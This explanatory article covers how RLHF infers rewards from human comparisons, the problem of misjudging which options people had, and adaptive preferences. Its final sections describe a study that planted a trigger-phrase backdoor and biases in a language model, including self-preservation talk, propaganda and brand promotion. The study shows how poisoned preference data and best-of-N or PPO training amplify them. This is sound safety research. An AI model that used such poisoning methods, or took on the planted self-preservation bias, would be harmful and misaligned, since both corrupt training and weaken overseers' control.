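# Learning Human Values from Restricted or Strategically Distorted Feedback

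## How a reward model is learned from people's choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially large language models, on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. People compare outputs and say which is better. Developers use these judgments to fit a reward model, a function that gives any output a score, and then train the system to produce outputs that score well. The method suits goals that people can recognize but cannot write down as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a tactful tone. For statisticians, RLHF is an estimation problem. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat each output as having an unobserved reward and each human judgment as noisy evidence about it.

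The people who supply the judgments are called labelers. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, describes their work in unusual detail, drawing on leaked instruction guides and an interview with a person who works on the prompts. OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real conversations with ChatGPT. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's replies. Clubic's *Oui, il y a vraiment des humains chez OpenAI*, a French account of the same investigation, adds that the contractor compares four replies, notes at least three points on which they match or miss the behavior OpenAI wants, and scores each reply from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve).

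The contractors mostly judge a reply's manner. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, they check that a reply answers the question and mark it down for flattery, a patronizing tone, too many emojis or claims to personal experience ("as a chef, I like to..."). They flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy. One contractor complained that the guidelines change often and sometimes contradict each other.

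Scoring four replies ranks them, which gives six pairwise comparisons, or fewer if some replies tie. Reward models in RLHF are usually trained on comparisons like these.

### The steps of RLHF

OpenAI set out its version of the method in 2022. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, a language model that had learned only to predict text, and hired 40 contractors on the strength of a screening test. The contractors first wrote good answers themselves, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts. Then came RLHF proper:

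1. Sample outputs. The current policy (the system in training, seen as a rule for choosing outputs) produces several answers to the same prompt.
2. Collect comparisons. Labelers rank the answers. The dataset for this step covered about 33,000 prompts.
3. Fit the reward model. A second network learns to predict which of two answers a labeler would prefer.
4. Train the policy. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its answers score higher under the reward model. This step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

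Developers can repeat the cycle with fresh samples. Labelers preferred the outputs of a model tuned this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They preferred the full-size tuned model's outputs to the original's 85% of the time.

In the last step, the reward model replaces the labelers and scores all the policy's answers, including answers unlike any that a labeler saw. Training moves the policy towards answers that score well, so the policy can learn to exploit any error in the reward model.

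*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an earlier OpenAI project, reports two findings that support asking people for comparisons instead of scores. In early trials, people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and in experiments on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Project Lily's seven-point scale suggests that OpenAI still sees a use for absolute ratings, although the theory remains cleanest for comparisons.

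### From comparisons to rewards

To get from "A is better than B" to a number, the learner needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of output $y$ given prompt $x$. The probability that a labeler prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

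Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring A to B equal A's reward minus B's. When two outputs have equal rewards, labelers are equally likely to choose either one. As the gap grows, they become more likely to choose the output with the higher reward, but the probability never reaches 1.

Fitting the reward model means choosing the function $r$ under which the recorded comparisons are most probable. With $n$ comparisons, where $y_{w,i}$ is the winner and $y_{l,i}$ the loser of the $i$-th, the learner maximizes the average log-likelihood

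$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

If $r$ is a weighted sum of features of the text, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the winner's features and the loser's, as Liu and colleagues point out. In practice, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the whole network on the comparisons.

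Suppose labelers prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, but never compare A with C. The log-odds of 73% are $\ln(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$, so A's reward exceeds B's by about 1, and B's exceeds C's by about 1. If C's reward is set to 0, B's is about 1 and A's is about 2. The gap of 2 between A and C gives $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$, so labelers should prefer A to C about 88% of the time. This prediction comes entirely from the assumption that reward differences add up.

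Nobody can collect every comparison, so it is useful that the model can predict the missing ones, but these predictions can be wrong. Suppose someone ran the third comparison, with as many labels as each of the other two, and A beat C only 60% of the time. No set of three rewards reproduces all three percentages. Maximum likelihood still returns three rewards, with gaps of about 0.46 between A and B and between B and C. These rewards imply that A beats B 61% of the time and C 72% of the time, and they don't match the observed rate for any of the three pairs.

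### Why only differences count

The rewards 102, 101 and 100 fit the example exactly as well as 2, 1 and 0, because the formula contains only differences between rewards. Economists say that data identify a quantity if an unlimited amount of data of that kind would determine it uniquely. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes identification as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from alternatives that would look the same. Comparisons cannot distinguish a reward function from the same function with a constant added. If labelers only compare answers to the same prompt, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

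For training the policy the missing constant does no harm. The usual objective in the last step is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this step, and the KL term measures how far the two have drifted apart. The number $\tau$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because a policy free to roam will find outputs that the reward model overrates. Adding a constant to every reward raises the objective equally for all policies, so the best policy stays the same. That policy gives each output a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$, and any constant cancels.

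Errors in the differences between rewards carry over to the trained policy. Suppose a reference model produces A, B and C equally often, and $\tau$ is 0.5. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the trained policy produces A about 87% of the time. If the fitted reward exaggerates A's lead over B by 1, the odds of A against B are multiplied by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they use the same labels, so the same distortions affect them.

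The missing constant matters for judging whether an answer is good, not just better than the others. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, A could be a good answer or only the least bad of three poor ones. Comparing answers doesn't show which, but scoring them can, as in Project Lily, where a score of 1 marks a reply as unacceptable.

### Choices from larger sets

Bradley-Terry covers a choice between two outputs. The general version, often called the Boltzmann model, covers a choice from any option set $S$, meaning the alternatives that the person could in fact choose between:

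$$P(y \mid x, S) = \frac{e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y' \in S} e^{\beta r(x,y')}}.$$

$\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the person almost always picks the best option. With two options and $\beta = 1$, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. A learner cannot separate $\beta$ from the scale of the rewards using choices alone, because a person with $\beta = 2$ who sees a reward gap of 0.5 behaves exactly like one with $\beta = 1$ who sees a gap of 1. Learners therefore fix $\beta$ by convention, usually at 1.

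Ziegler and colleagues used this form directly. Their labelers picked the best of four continuations of a text, which let them compare more options for each prompt they read. The reward model was trained to maximize the logarithm of the probability above (the paper prints the loss without its minus sign). They normalized the scores to mean 0 and variance 1 over the original model's outputs to keep the scale steady. For style tasks, 5,000 such choices were enough for people to prefer the tuned model to the original 86% of the time.

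If a labeler sees A, B and C from the example together, the Boltzmann model predicts that they will choose A about 67% of the time, B about 24% and C about 9%. The odds of A against B are still about 2.7 to 1, the same as when the labeler saw only those two, because adding an option reduces the probabilities of the others by the same proportion.

The formula also applies to much more than ranking tasks. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that many sorts of human behavior are choices of this kind, often implicit ones. A person who demonstrates a task has chosen one course of action from all those available. A person who pushes a robot arm aside or switches the robot off has chosen that over letting it carry on. This lets a learner combine very different evidence about one reward function. But the learner also has to work out which alternatives to include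 in the sum in the denominator, because a demonstration doesn't come with a list of what the demonstrator might have done instead.

### What a label stands for

A fitted reward summarizes what labelers chose, but whether it should steer a system depends on why their choices should count. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three answers. On the extension model, labelers apply the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge, and the designers may overrule any label they disagree with. On the evidence model, labelers know things the designers do not, such as whether a medication dosage is correct or what a community finds offensive. On the authority model, a representative group of labelers has the standing to settle a question, as a small legislature would, even where no independent standard exists.

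InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure aligns the model to a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values. They also used agreement with the researchers' own labels to select contractors. Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant fits the evidence model better, because its crowdworkers largely decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Coyne's example of authority is jury learning, a 2022 proposal in which the developer openly decides whose labels count and in what proportion. Project Lily looks mostly like extension, because its guides describe in detail what OpenAI wants.

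What counts as a distorted label depends on this distinction. Suppose a contractor scores a reply 3 where the designers would have given it 6. Under extension, the score is an error to correct. If the question is what the public finds offensive, it is one more observation of the public, and under authority it is closer to a vote. Coyne therefore objects to screening labelers by their agreement with designers or each other when the aim is to represent a population. Many instructions don't specify which role the labeler has. A labeler who must judge whether an answer is "helpful, truthful, and harmless" cannot tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or a personal view. Coyne proposes a separate pipeline for each sort of question, in which designers would decide tone by their own taste and a representative group would decide political controversies. Coyne concedes that how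 to weigh the pipelines against each other is unresolved.

### What the inference takes for granted

Whatever role the labelers have, inferring a reward from their choices relies on several assumptions about how they made them. One is that the learner knows the option set. This seems easy in a task like Project Lily's, since the software can record which four replies it displayed. For demonstrations and corrections, the learner has to guess the option set, and a wrong guess changes the denominator of the Boltzmann formula and therefore the inferred rewards.

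The data must also contain the comparisons that the reward depends on. If labelers compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs, the data determine the difference in reward within each pair but not whether A is better than C. A network will still score all four outputs by extrapolating from the features they share. The problem is worst for outputs that appear only after training has changed the policy. In the InstructGPT work, most comparisons involved outputs from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

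The method also depends on people judging well. Bradley-Terry allows only for random mistakes that become rarer as the gap in reward grows. If people make systematic mistakes, the reward model learns them. Ziegler and colleagues probably saw this happen when they trained models to summarize articles. The models learned to copy whole sentences, and labelers preferred the results even to summaries written by people. One possible explanation, according to the researchers, is that some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Fitting a single reward function to everyone's comparisons also assumes that people have no real disagreements.

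Finally, labelers have to report their preferences carefully and honestly. Some do not do the judging at all. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that several contractors on OpenAI projects have lost their jobs for having an AI system do the work. Carelessness is hard to see in the data, because a random click and an honest answer to a close question look the same. If half of the answers in the earlier example were coin flips, A's win rate over B would fall from 73% to about 62%, and the fitted gap would shrink from 1 to 0.47. The learner would rate A and B as nearly equally good. A labeler with a stake in how the system turns out also has a reason to report a preference that they do not hold, and the likelihood gives that report the same weight as a sincere one.

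## When the learner is wrong about which options a person had

If a learner is wrong about which options a person had, it puts the wrong options into the denominator of the Boltzmann formula and can draw a false conclusion from a sincere and careful choice. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) study this error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*.

Their example is a shopper buying peanuts. The shop stocks an expensive packet with flashy packaging and a cheaper, duller packet with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that watches the purchase and assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

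Suppose the robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses. Either the shopper likes the packaging, and the flashy packet's reward is 2 higher than the dull one's, or the shopper wants cheap peanuts, and it is 2 lower. A shopper who saw only the flashy packet would buy it under both hypotheses, so the purchase is no evidence either way and the robot should stay at 50/50. If the robot assumes that the shopper saw both packets, it gives the purchase a probability of $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$ under the first hypothesis and $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$ under the second. Bayes' rule then gives

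$$P(\text{likes packaging} \mid \text{bought flashy}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.12} = 0.88.$$

Each further purchase of the same kind multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. After three shopping trips, the robot assigns 99.8% probability to its conclusion, although it still has no evidence for it.

Software that logs every reply on a labeler's screen doesn't record which ones the labeler read. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of methods for data that cannot determine a single answer, treats an option that a person lacked and an option that a person never considered as the same problem. In both cases, the choice may reveal a preference, or only that the person had no other option or considered none.

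### Five ways to get the set wrong

Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by how the options the person had overlap with the options the learner assumes they had, and by where the best option for the person, out of both sets, lies. The classification leaves out cases where the person picks something outside the learner's set, because the learner can then detect that its assumption is wrong and fall back on a safe default.

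To compare the classes, the researchers simulated both the person and the learner in four grid worlds of 20 by 20 squares. The person demonstrated a path of up to 35 steps from the upper left corner. The reward is a weighted sum of the lava on the squares crossed, a bonus for reaching a goal in the lower right corner, and a fixed amount for every step. The learner knew the size of the bonus and had to infer the other two weights. For each class, the researchers drew six pairs of option sets in each world, for a total of 24 runs. The person always demonstrated the best path in their own set. The learner formed one belief using the person's true set and another using the wrong set, and the researchers planned a path from each belief. Regret is the true reward of the first path minus that of the second. It can be negative because a wrong set sometimes happens to move the belief towards the truth.

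| Class | The best option is in | The learner's set | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | both sets | is part of the person's set | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | both sets | contains the person's set and more | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | both sets | overlaps the person's set in part | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | the learner's set only | contains the person's set and more | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| B3 | the learner's set only | overlaps the person's set in part | 2.06 | 6.38 |

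There is no class B1, because a learner's set that lies inside the person's set cannot contain anything the person lacks.

Median regret was 0 in every class because most of the wrong sets did not shift the belief far enough to change the robot's path. The B3 average comes from a few runs with very high regret. The worst had a regret of 24.7, about half of the class total. With 24 runs, the standard error of the B3 mean is about 1.3, so 2.06 is a rough estimate.

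In one B3 example, a person who dislikes lava and long walks had only two paths, both poor, and chose the one with slightly less lava. The learner's set of options included the chosen path and several shorter paths with less lava, but not the path the person had rejected. The chosen path was the longest in that set and had the most lava, so the learner inferred that the person likes lava and long walks.

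In class B2, the options the learner thinks the person had include everything the person rejected, so the choice still gives the learner some correct evidence. In a B2 version of the same example, the learner correctly inferred that the person dislikes lava and was wrong only about long walks. But if the person had only one option, they rejected nothing, and the learner may get no correct evidence. If the peanut shopper would really have preferred the cheap packet, that case belongs to B2, and the robot still learns the opposite of the shopper's true preference.

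### Why some errors cancel

The pooled A1 and A2 runs have an average regret of exactly zero. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average must be zero under two conditions when one option set is drawn at random for the person to choose from and another for the learner to assume. First, the draw must be symmetric, so that for any two sets X and Y, the person is as likely to get X while the learner assumes Y as to get Y while the learner assumes X. Second, the person must choose the same option, $c$, from either set.

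Suppose the person chooses $c$ from option set X, but the learner assumes the options were Y. Interpreting $c$ as a choice from X gives the correct belief, and interpreting it as a choice from Y gives the mistaken one. Regret is the robot's reward with the correct belief minus its reward with the mistaken one. If the sets are swapped, the person still chooses $c$, so the same two beliefs arise, but the one that was mistaken is now correct. Regret therefore has the same size and the opposite sign. Since the two arrangements are equally likely, expected regret is zero. The same argument applies to any measure that changes sign when the sets are swapped.

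The proof depends almost entirely on the symmetry condition. Given that condition, the argument would hold for any learning rule, good or bad, that depends only on the choice and the assumed set. Real errors tend to be mostly in one direction. An engineer who lists every movement a robot arm can make will overestimate its users' options much more often than underestimate them. The same-choice condition also excludes B2 and B3, because a person who had the best option would have taken it. The simulation adds little support. The A1 and A2 figures mirror each other to the last digit, which is very unlikely with independent random draws. The A2 runs were probably the A1 runs with the sets exchanged, in which case the match follows from the algebra and isn't further evidence.

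### Assume a large set or a small one?

Freedman and colleagues tentatively advise designers to assume a large option set. A large set makes the harmless class A2 more likely if the person had the best option, and tends to turn B3 into B2 if they did not.

In one of the paper's experiments, set in a fifth grid world, the simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, because people often take "goal" to mean the end of a journey. The best path avoided the lava but did not end at the goal, so the person never considered it and demonstrated a long path through lava. The learner assumed the person had chosen from a large set containing every path that would be best under some possible reward, so it treated the lava-free path as one the person had rejected. Regret was 0.666, nearly three times the B2 average. This was a single run, but it used a plausible human bias, whereas the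 main experiment used random sets.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) give the opposite advice in *I Know What You Meant*. In their example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. An unskilled user can't keep the cup level and at best avoids tipping it over. If the robot assumes the user could have made any movement, it infers that the user wanted to spill some coffee. They prove that, with a perfectly rational user, a robot that overestimates the option set can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates it will at worst learn nothing, which is what should have happened to the peanut robot.

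Waiting for users to reveal their option sets takes too long, because users demonstrate what they want rather than everything they could do. Suppose a user can either tilt a cup or flip it over, and chooses fairly reliably ($\beta = 5$). After 50 demonstrations, the chance that the robot has seen a flip is at most 29%.

Jonnavittula and Losey therefore build a small set of alternatives around each demonstration. They generate versions with small random disturbances, fewer joystick commands, or steadier commands, assuming the user could easily have produced these instead. These versions spill more coffee than the real demonstration, so the robot infers that the user was trying to keep the cup level.

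The researchers tested the method on ten students with a real robot arm and three tasks: the coffee task, dropping trash behind an obstacle, and stacking a marker. Each student gave three to five demonstrations per task. The robot estimated the reward more accurately and behaved better than when it assumed that any demonstration was possible. It also did better than a robot that considered only random disturbances, and the students rated it higher. But users could not demonstrate what they wanted in any of the tasks, by design. That is where assuming a small set of options should help most, and the study did not test users who could demonstrate what they wanted.

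The two recommendations guard against different mistakes. Assuming a large set keeps the learner from leaving out something the person rejected, the mistake that makes B3 so damaging, while a small set keeps it from treating options the person never had as available, as in the peanut, goal and coffee examples. A designer has to judge which mistake is more likely. With inexperienced users of a difficult interface, the learner will probably assume options they never had.

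The two papers' results on confidence also differ. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that overestimating the set makes a robot overconfident, but in the grid worlds it left the learner underconfident in class A2. The proof assumes a person who never errs, so each choice either rules out a hypothesis or doesn't, and extra options can only rule out more. With noisy choices, an extra option can weaken the evidence. Suppose the peanut shopper did see both packets, so 88% is the right answer, but the robot adds a third packet that wasn't there. Under each hypothesis about what the shopper wants, the real packet they would prefer scores 2 and the other scores 0. The third packet scores 1 if the shopper likes packaging and 0 if they want cheap peanuts. Adding it lowers the robot's confidence to 86%. Jonnavittula and Losey's own simulations included noisy users and still showed overconfidence, so whether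 the learner becomes overconfident or underconfident seems to depend on which options it adds.

Freedman and colleagues also suggested that a robot could check its assumed set of options with the person. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a related method, in which a robot identifies the task features that a person's teaching left unclear and then asks the person to compare paths. The method addresses uncertainty about the reward, but not about which options the person had.

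### Evidence from real purchases

Economists have studied the same problem with data on what people buy. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2021) examines the deductibles that households chose for car collision insurance. For more than three in four households, the paper's model can explain the choice only if the household chose from a limited set of deductibles.

Treating people's option sets as unknown can reverse the estimated ranking of two options. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) estimates what each brand's share would be if every buyer considered all the brands. In one market, brand K ranks first with 29% and brand O fourth with 17% when the analyst takes the option sets as known. Treating the sets as unobserved puts O first with 50% and K fourth with 10%. Buyers with different option sets also had different preferences,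 so an analyst can't assume that the sets vary at random.

These estimates depend on models, and nobody knows the buyers' true option sets, so laboratory experiments give a better check. If buyers consider every product, a slight increase in A's price sends buyers to B at the same rate as a slight increase in B's price sends buyers to A. If a price change also affects which products buyers notice, the two rates can differ. In *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, Abaluck and Adams (2017) use that difference to infer how often buyers consider each product. In a lab experiment, they recovered both the preferences and the probabilities of consideration from final choices alone. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) reports another experiment, which varied how much effort it took to consider the options. What people considered changed with the effort required, while the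 data were consistent with stable preferences. This supports treating the reward and the option set as separate things to estimate.

An analyst can also avoid guessing the full option set. Under the Boltzmann model, the odds between two options do not depend on what else was available, so the analyst can drop any option whose availability is in doubt. If a household buys one brand one week and another the next, and its option set stays the same, both brands must have been available in both weeks. The analyst can then study how the choice between them responded to prices. *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2021) calls such a collection of past choices a "sufficient set" if it lies within the person's true option set. The approach needs care, since Guevara's *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation"* objects that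 the survey uses the theorem behind it imprecisely.

### Options a person does not know about

The peanut shopper could have bought the cheap packet but did not know it was there. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) handles such cases by inferring people's beliefs and preferences together. It describes a person by how much they value each restaurant in a small grid town, which restaurants they think are open, how randomly they act, and how strongly immediate pleasure tempts them. The algorithm calculates how probable the person's observed route is under every combination of these properties.

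In one example, a person takes a long route to the Vegetarian Cafe, past a Noodle Shop that is closed. They may have been avoiding a tempting Donut Store on the shorter route, or they may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The route is good evidence that they like noodles if they believed the shop was open, but no evidence about noodles if they knew it was closed. The algorithm gives each explanation a probability, whereas a learner that assumed the person had full knowledge would have to attribute the detour to temptation or random error.

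To compare the algorithm with people, Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this route and 31 others to explain a route that ends at the more distant of two Donut Stores. In both cases, people and the algorithm agreed on the three best explanations and ranked false beliefs and plain preferences ahead of temptation. This shows that the algorithm reasons much as onlookers do, but onlookers can be wrong, and nobody could check their explanations because the walkers were fictional. The researchers say that the field needs a better standard than human guesses.

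Comparisons can sometimes separate goals from beliefs more cleanly. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), two simulated people share a goal but have different false beliefs about their environment. Each compares pairs of unfinished paths by adding the reward along each path to their own estimate of what its end point is worth. False beliefs distort the estimates but not the reward. A learner that modeled the two parts separately recovered the same reward function from both people's choices. The simulated people followed the learner's formula exactly, which real people may not do.

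### When limited options change what people want

All these repairs assume that limited options affect what people choose but not what they want. Suppose the shop has stocked only the flashy packet for years and the shopper has come to like it. The shop now displays both packets, and the shopper notices both but still chooses the flashy one. A learner with the correct option set infers, correctly, that the shopper prefers it. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, one formed to fit what was available. In the Boltzmann formula, the reward $r$ now depends on past option sets, so correcting the denominator does not remove their influence.

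In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) discusses a more serious case than the peanut example, taken from the economist Amartya Sen. People who have had few opportunities and little hope may come to accept deprivation, and want less because they mistakenly believe they can expect no more. An AI system that serves their preferences would then act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination. Gabriel concludes that even perfect alignment with people's preferences does not guarantee an ethical result.

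One response is to aim for what people would want if they were rational and well informed. Gabriel points out that designers would then have to apply a "corrective lens" to the preferences they observe, and that they cannot determine from the data which lens to use. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) add in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a changed preference is not always better informed than the old one. It is better informed when someone has learned a new fact, which is a reason to follow it, but not when someone has adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment. Information alone therefore does not settle which preference a system should serve.

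One objection is that overriding what people say they want is paternalistic. A system that discounts a preference because hard circumstances produced it replaces the person's idea of a good life with its designers' idea. It would do this most to people with few options, because their preferences are the ones it would most often discount. Circumstances also shape everyone's preferences, so their influence alone cannot justify dismissing one. Gabriel takes this danger seriously and argues that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, so that nobody imposes a view on everyone else.

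Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show why more data would not settle the dispute. In one example, Alice asks an AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order fast food. If the assistant honors her first request, it overrides what she wants now. In another, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he dislikes at first but would come to value. Most readers will think the system should leave Bob alone, but a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable. The rewards and probabilities do not determine whether a change in someone's wants was legitimate, so designers must also make a moral judgment.

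The dispute also affects how developers measure success. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that developers cannot tell whether a system respects people's agency or gets compliance by shaping what they want if they measure only how well it satisfies expressed preferences. A system that narrowed people's options until they wanted what it offered would score well on this measure.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a good assistant helps people make informed choices, leaves the decision to them and lets their values develop without manipulation. This standard rules out both overriding people and simply obeying them. If someone has adapted to a narrow life, the assistant could point out options they had stopped considering and accept the answer if they still decline. This answers much of the charge of paternalism, although pointing out an option also influences people. Carroll and colleagues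 compared eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change. All eight either allowed undesirable influence or were so cautious that in many situations the best policy was to do nothing.

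## When the model being trained supplies the options

In RLHF for language models, the model being trained usually generates the options. Its tendencies determine which answers appear, which traits occur together in them, and how many versions of each answer there are. Developers can select from these samples, for instance to make each comparison more informative, but they can't select an answer the model didn't write.

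### How training can amplify a bias that labelers did not want

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes a failure in which the model being trained influences the comparisons, and RLHF then reinforces behavior nobody wanted. This can happen because the model itself generates the answers being compared, and because a comparison records which answer is better but not why. Despite the name, the model doesn't have to intend to tamper or know that it is being trained.

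In their example, half of a model's answers are helpful and safe but keep mentioning "AI". The other half are poor and never mention it. When a labeler compares two random answers, half the time both are the same kind, and the choice gives no evidence about the keyword. Otherwise, the labeler picks the better answer, which always contains "AI".

Suppose the reward model scores an answer as $w_q q + w_k k$, where $q$ is 1 for a good answer and $k$ is 1 for an answer with the keyword. In every mixed pair, the winner has $q = k = 1$ and the loser has $q = k = 0$, so the difference in reward is $w_q + w_k$. The comparisons identify this sum but not the two weights separately. A reward model that rewards only quality fits them exactly as well as one that rewards only the keyword. If the fit also penalizes large squared weights, as many do, it splits the sum equally between the two weights.

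Training then makes the keyword more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the size of the change for any trait that an answer either has or lacks. If a share $p$ of the reference model's answers have the trait, and $p'$ of the trained policy's answers do, then

$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ over the reference model's answers with the trait, $m_0$ is the same average over those without it, and $Z$ is the average over all of them. The trait spreads exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. If every answer with the keyword scores 1 higher than every answer without it, and $\tau$ is 0.5, training raises the keyword's share from 50% to 88%. The formula doesn't depend on why those answers score higher, so the keyword spreads even if the reward model scores only quality.

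### What the experiments found

Hahm and colleagues planted the bias themselves. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available language model, on two kinds of answers written by another model. The good answers had to be accurate and safe and use "AI" often, while the poor ones had to order the user to do something harmful, without any warning. The researchers tied this behavior to prompts containing "can you" to imitate a hidden backdoor. The fine-tuned model used "AI" in 42% of its answers to such prompts and 12% of its answers to others.

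GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts in place of the labelers, and the researchers paired the best answer with the worst. In 41% of pairs only the best answer contained "AI", and in 0.1% only the worst did. When twenty people recruited online did the same task on about 1,000 prompts, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without the keyword "AI" higher 79% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 77% of such pairs.

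The researchers then optimized against the learned preferences in three ways, using PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm), direct preference optimization and best-of-N sampling. Best-of-N sampling leaves the model unchanged, draws N answers and returns the highest-scoring one.

| Experiment | Starting model | Method | Answers with "AI" before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
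| Main experiment | Qwen2.5-7B | PPO or direct preference optimization | 19% | 100% |
| Main experiment | Qwen2.5-7B | best of 16 | 20% | 60% |
| Another base model | Llama-3.1-8B | best of 16 | 24% | 78% |
| No trigger phrase | Qwen2.5-7B | best of 16 | 45% | 97% |
| Biased answers only slightly better | Qwen2.5-7B | best of 16 | 11% | 33% |
| Ordinary model, biased reward model | Qwen3-4B | PPO | 10% | 21% |
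| Ordinary model, biased reward model | Llama-3.2-3B | PPO | 11% | 15% |

When the biased and unbiased answers were about equally good, the bias did not grow. This is the best evidence that the bias grows because it is linked to answer quality.

The model trained with PPO put the keyword in essentially every answer, although only a fifth of the prompts contained the trigger, "can you". The settings made it easy for the bias to spread this way because $\tau$, the penalty weight on drifting, was only 0.001. With that value, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds between two answers by about 22,000 at the optimum.

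Hahm and colleagues also planted nine biases that were more consequential: propaganda for sexism, populism or militarism; promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike; and talk of self-preservation, acquiring resources or improving the model's own reasoning. Best-of-N sampling amplified all nine. The researchers also mixed biased pairs into an ordinary dataset. When 5% of the pairs had a biased winner and an unbiased loser, the bias grew about as much as with the original tampered data.

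Independent reward models did not solve the problem. The researchers tried four that were not trained on the tampered comparisons, and all four scored answers without the keyword "AI" higher when the content was otherwise similar. The bias still grew under best-of-N sampling, because that method can only select from answers the model already generates, and the planted model's good answers mostly contained the keyword. Reinforcement learning might have found good answers without the keyword, but the researchers did not try it with these reward models.

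### What a planted bias implies for ordinary models

Hahm and colleagues say it is an open question whether alignment tampering arises in normal training. Their experiments show what RLHF does when bias and quality are correlated, but not how often that happens. The quality gap in the main experiment was also extreme, since responses that didn't mention "AI" usually gave harmful advice. The bias still tripled in the more realistic version, where biased responses were only slightly better.

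The two ordinary models in the table come closest to normal training, although they too learned from a reward model fitted to the planted model's answers. Their bias grew far less. Shapira and colleagues' formula suggests another reason for caution about the size of the effect. Under light training, the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is largest when half of the answers have the trait, as in the keyword example. With the same reward gap, a trait found in 2% of answers would gain only about a thirteenth as much, though heavy training can still make a rare trait common.

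Some links between quality and unwanted traits seem to arise without anyone planting them. Hahm and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models trained to prefer truthful statements also showed a political bias. A malicious supplier of training data could also create such a link on purpose, without corrupting any labels.

### Attempts to remove the bias

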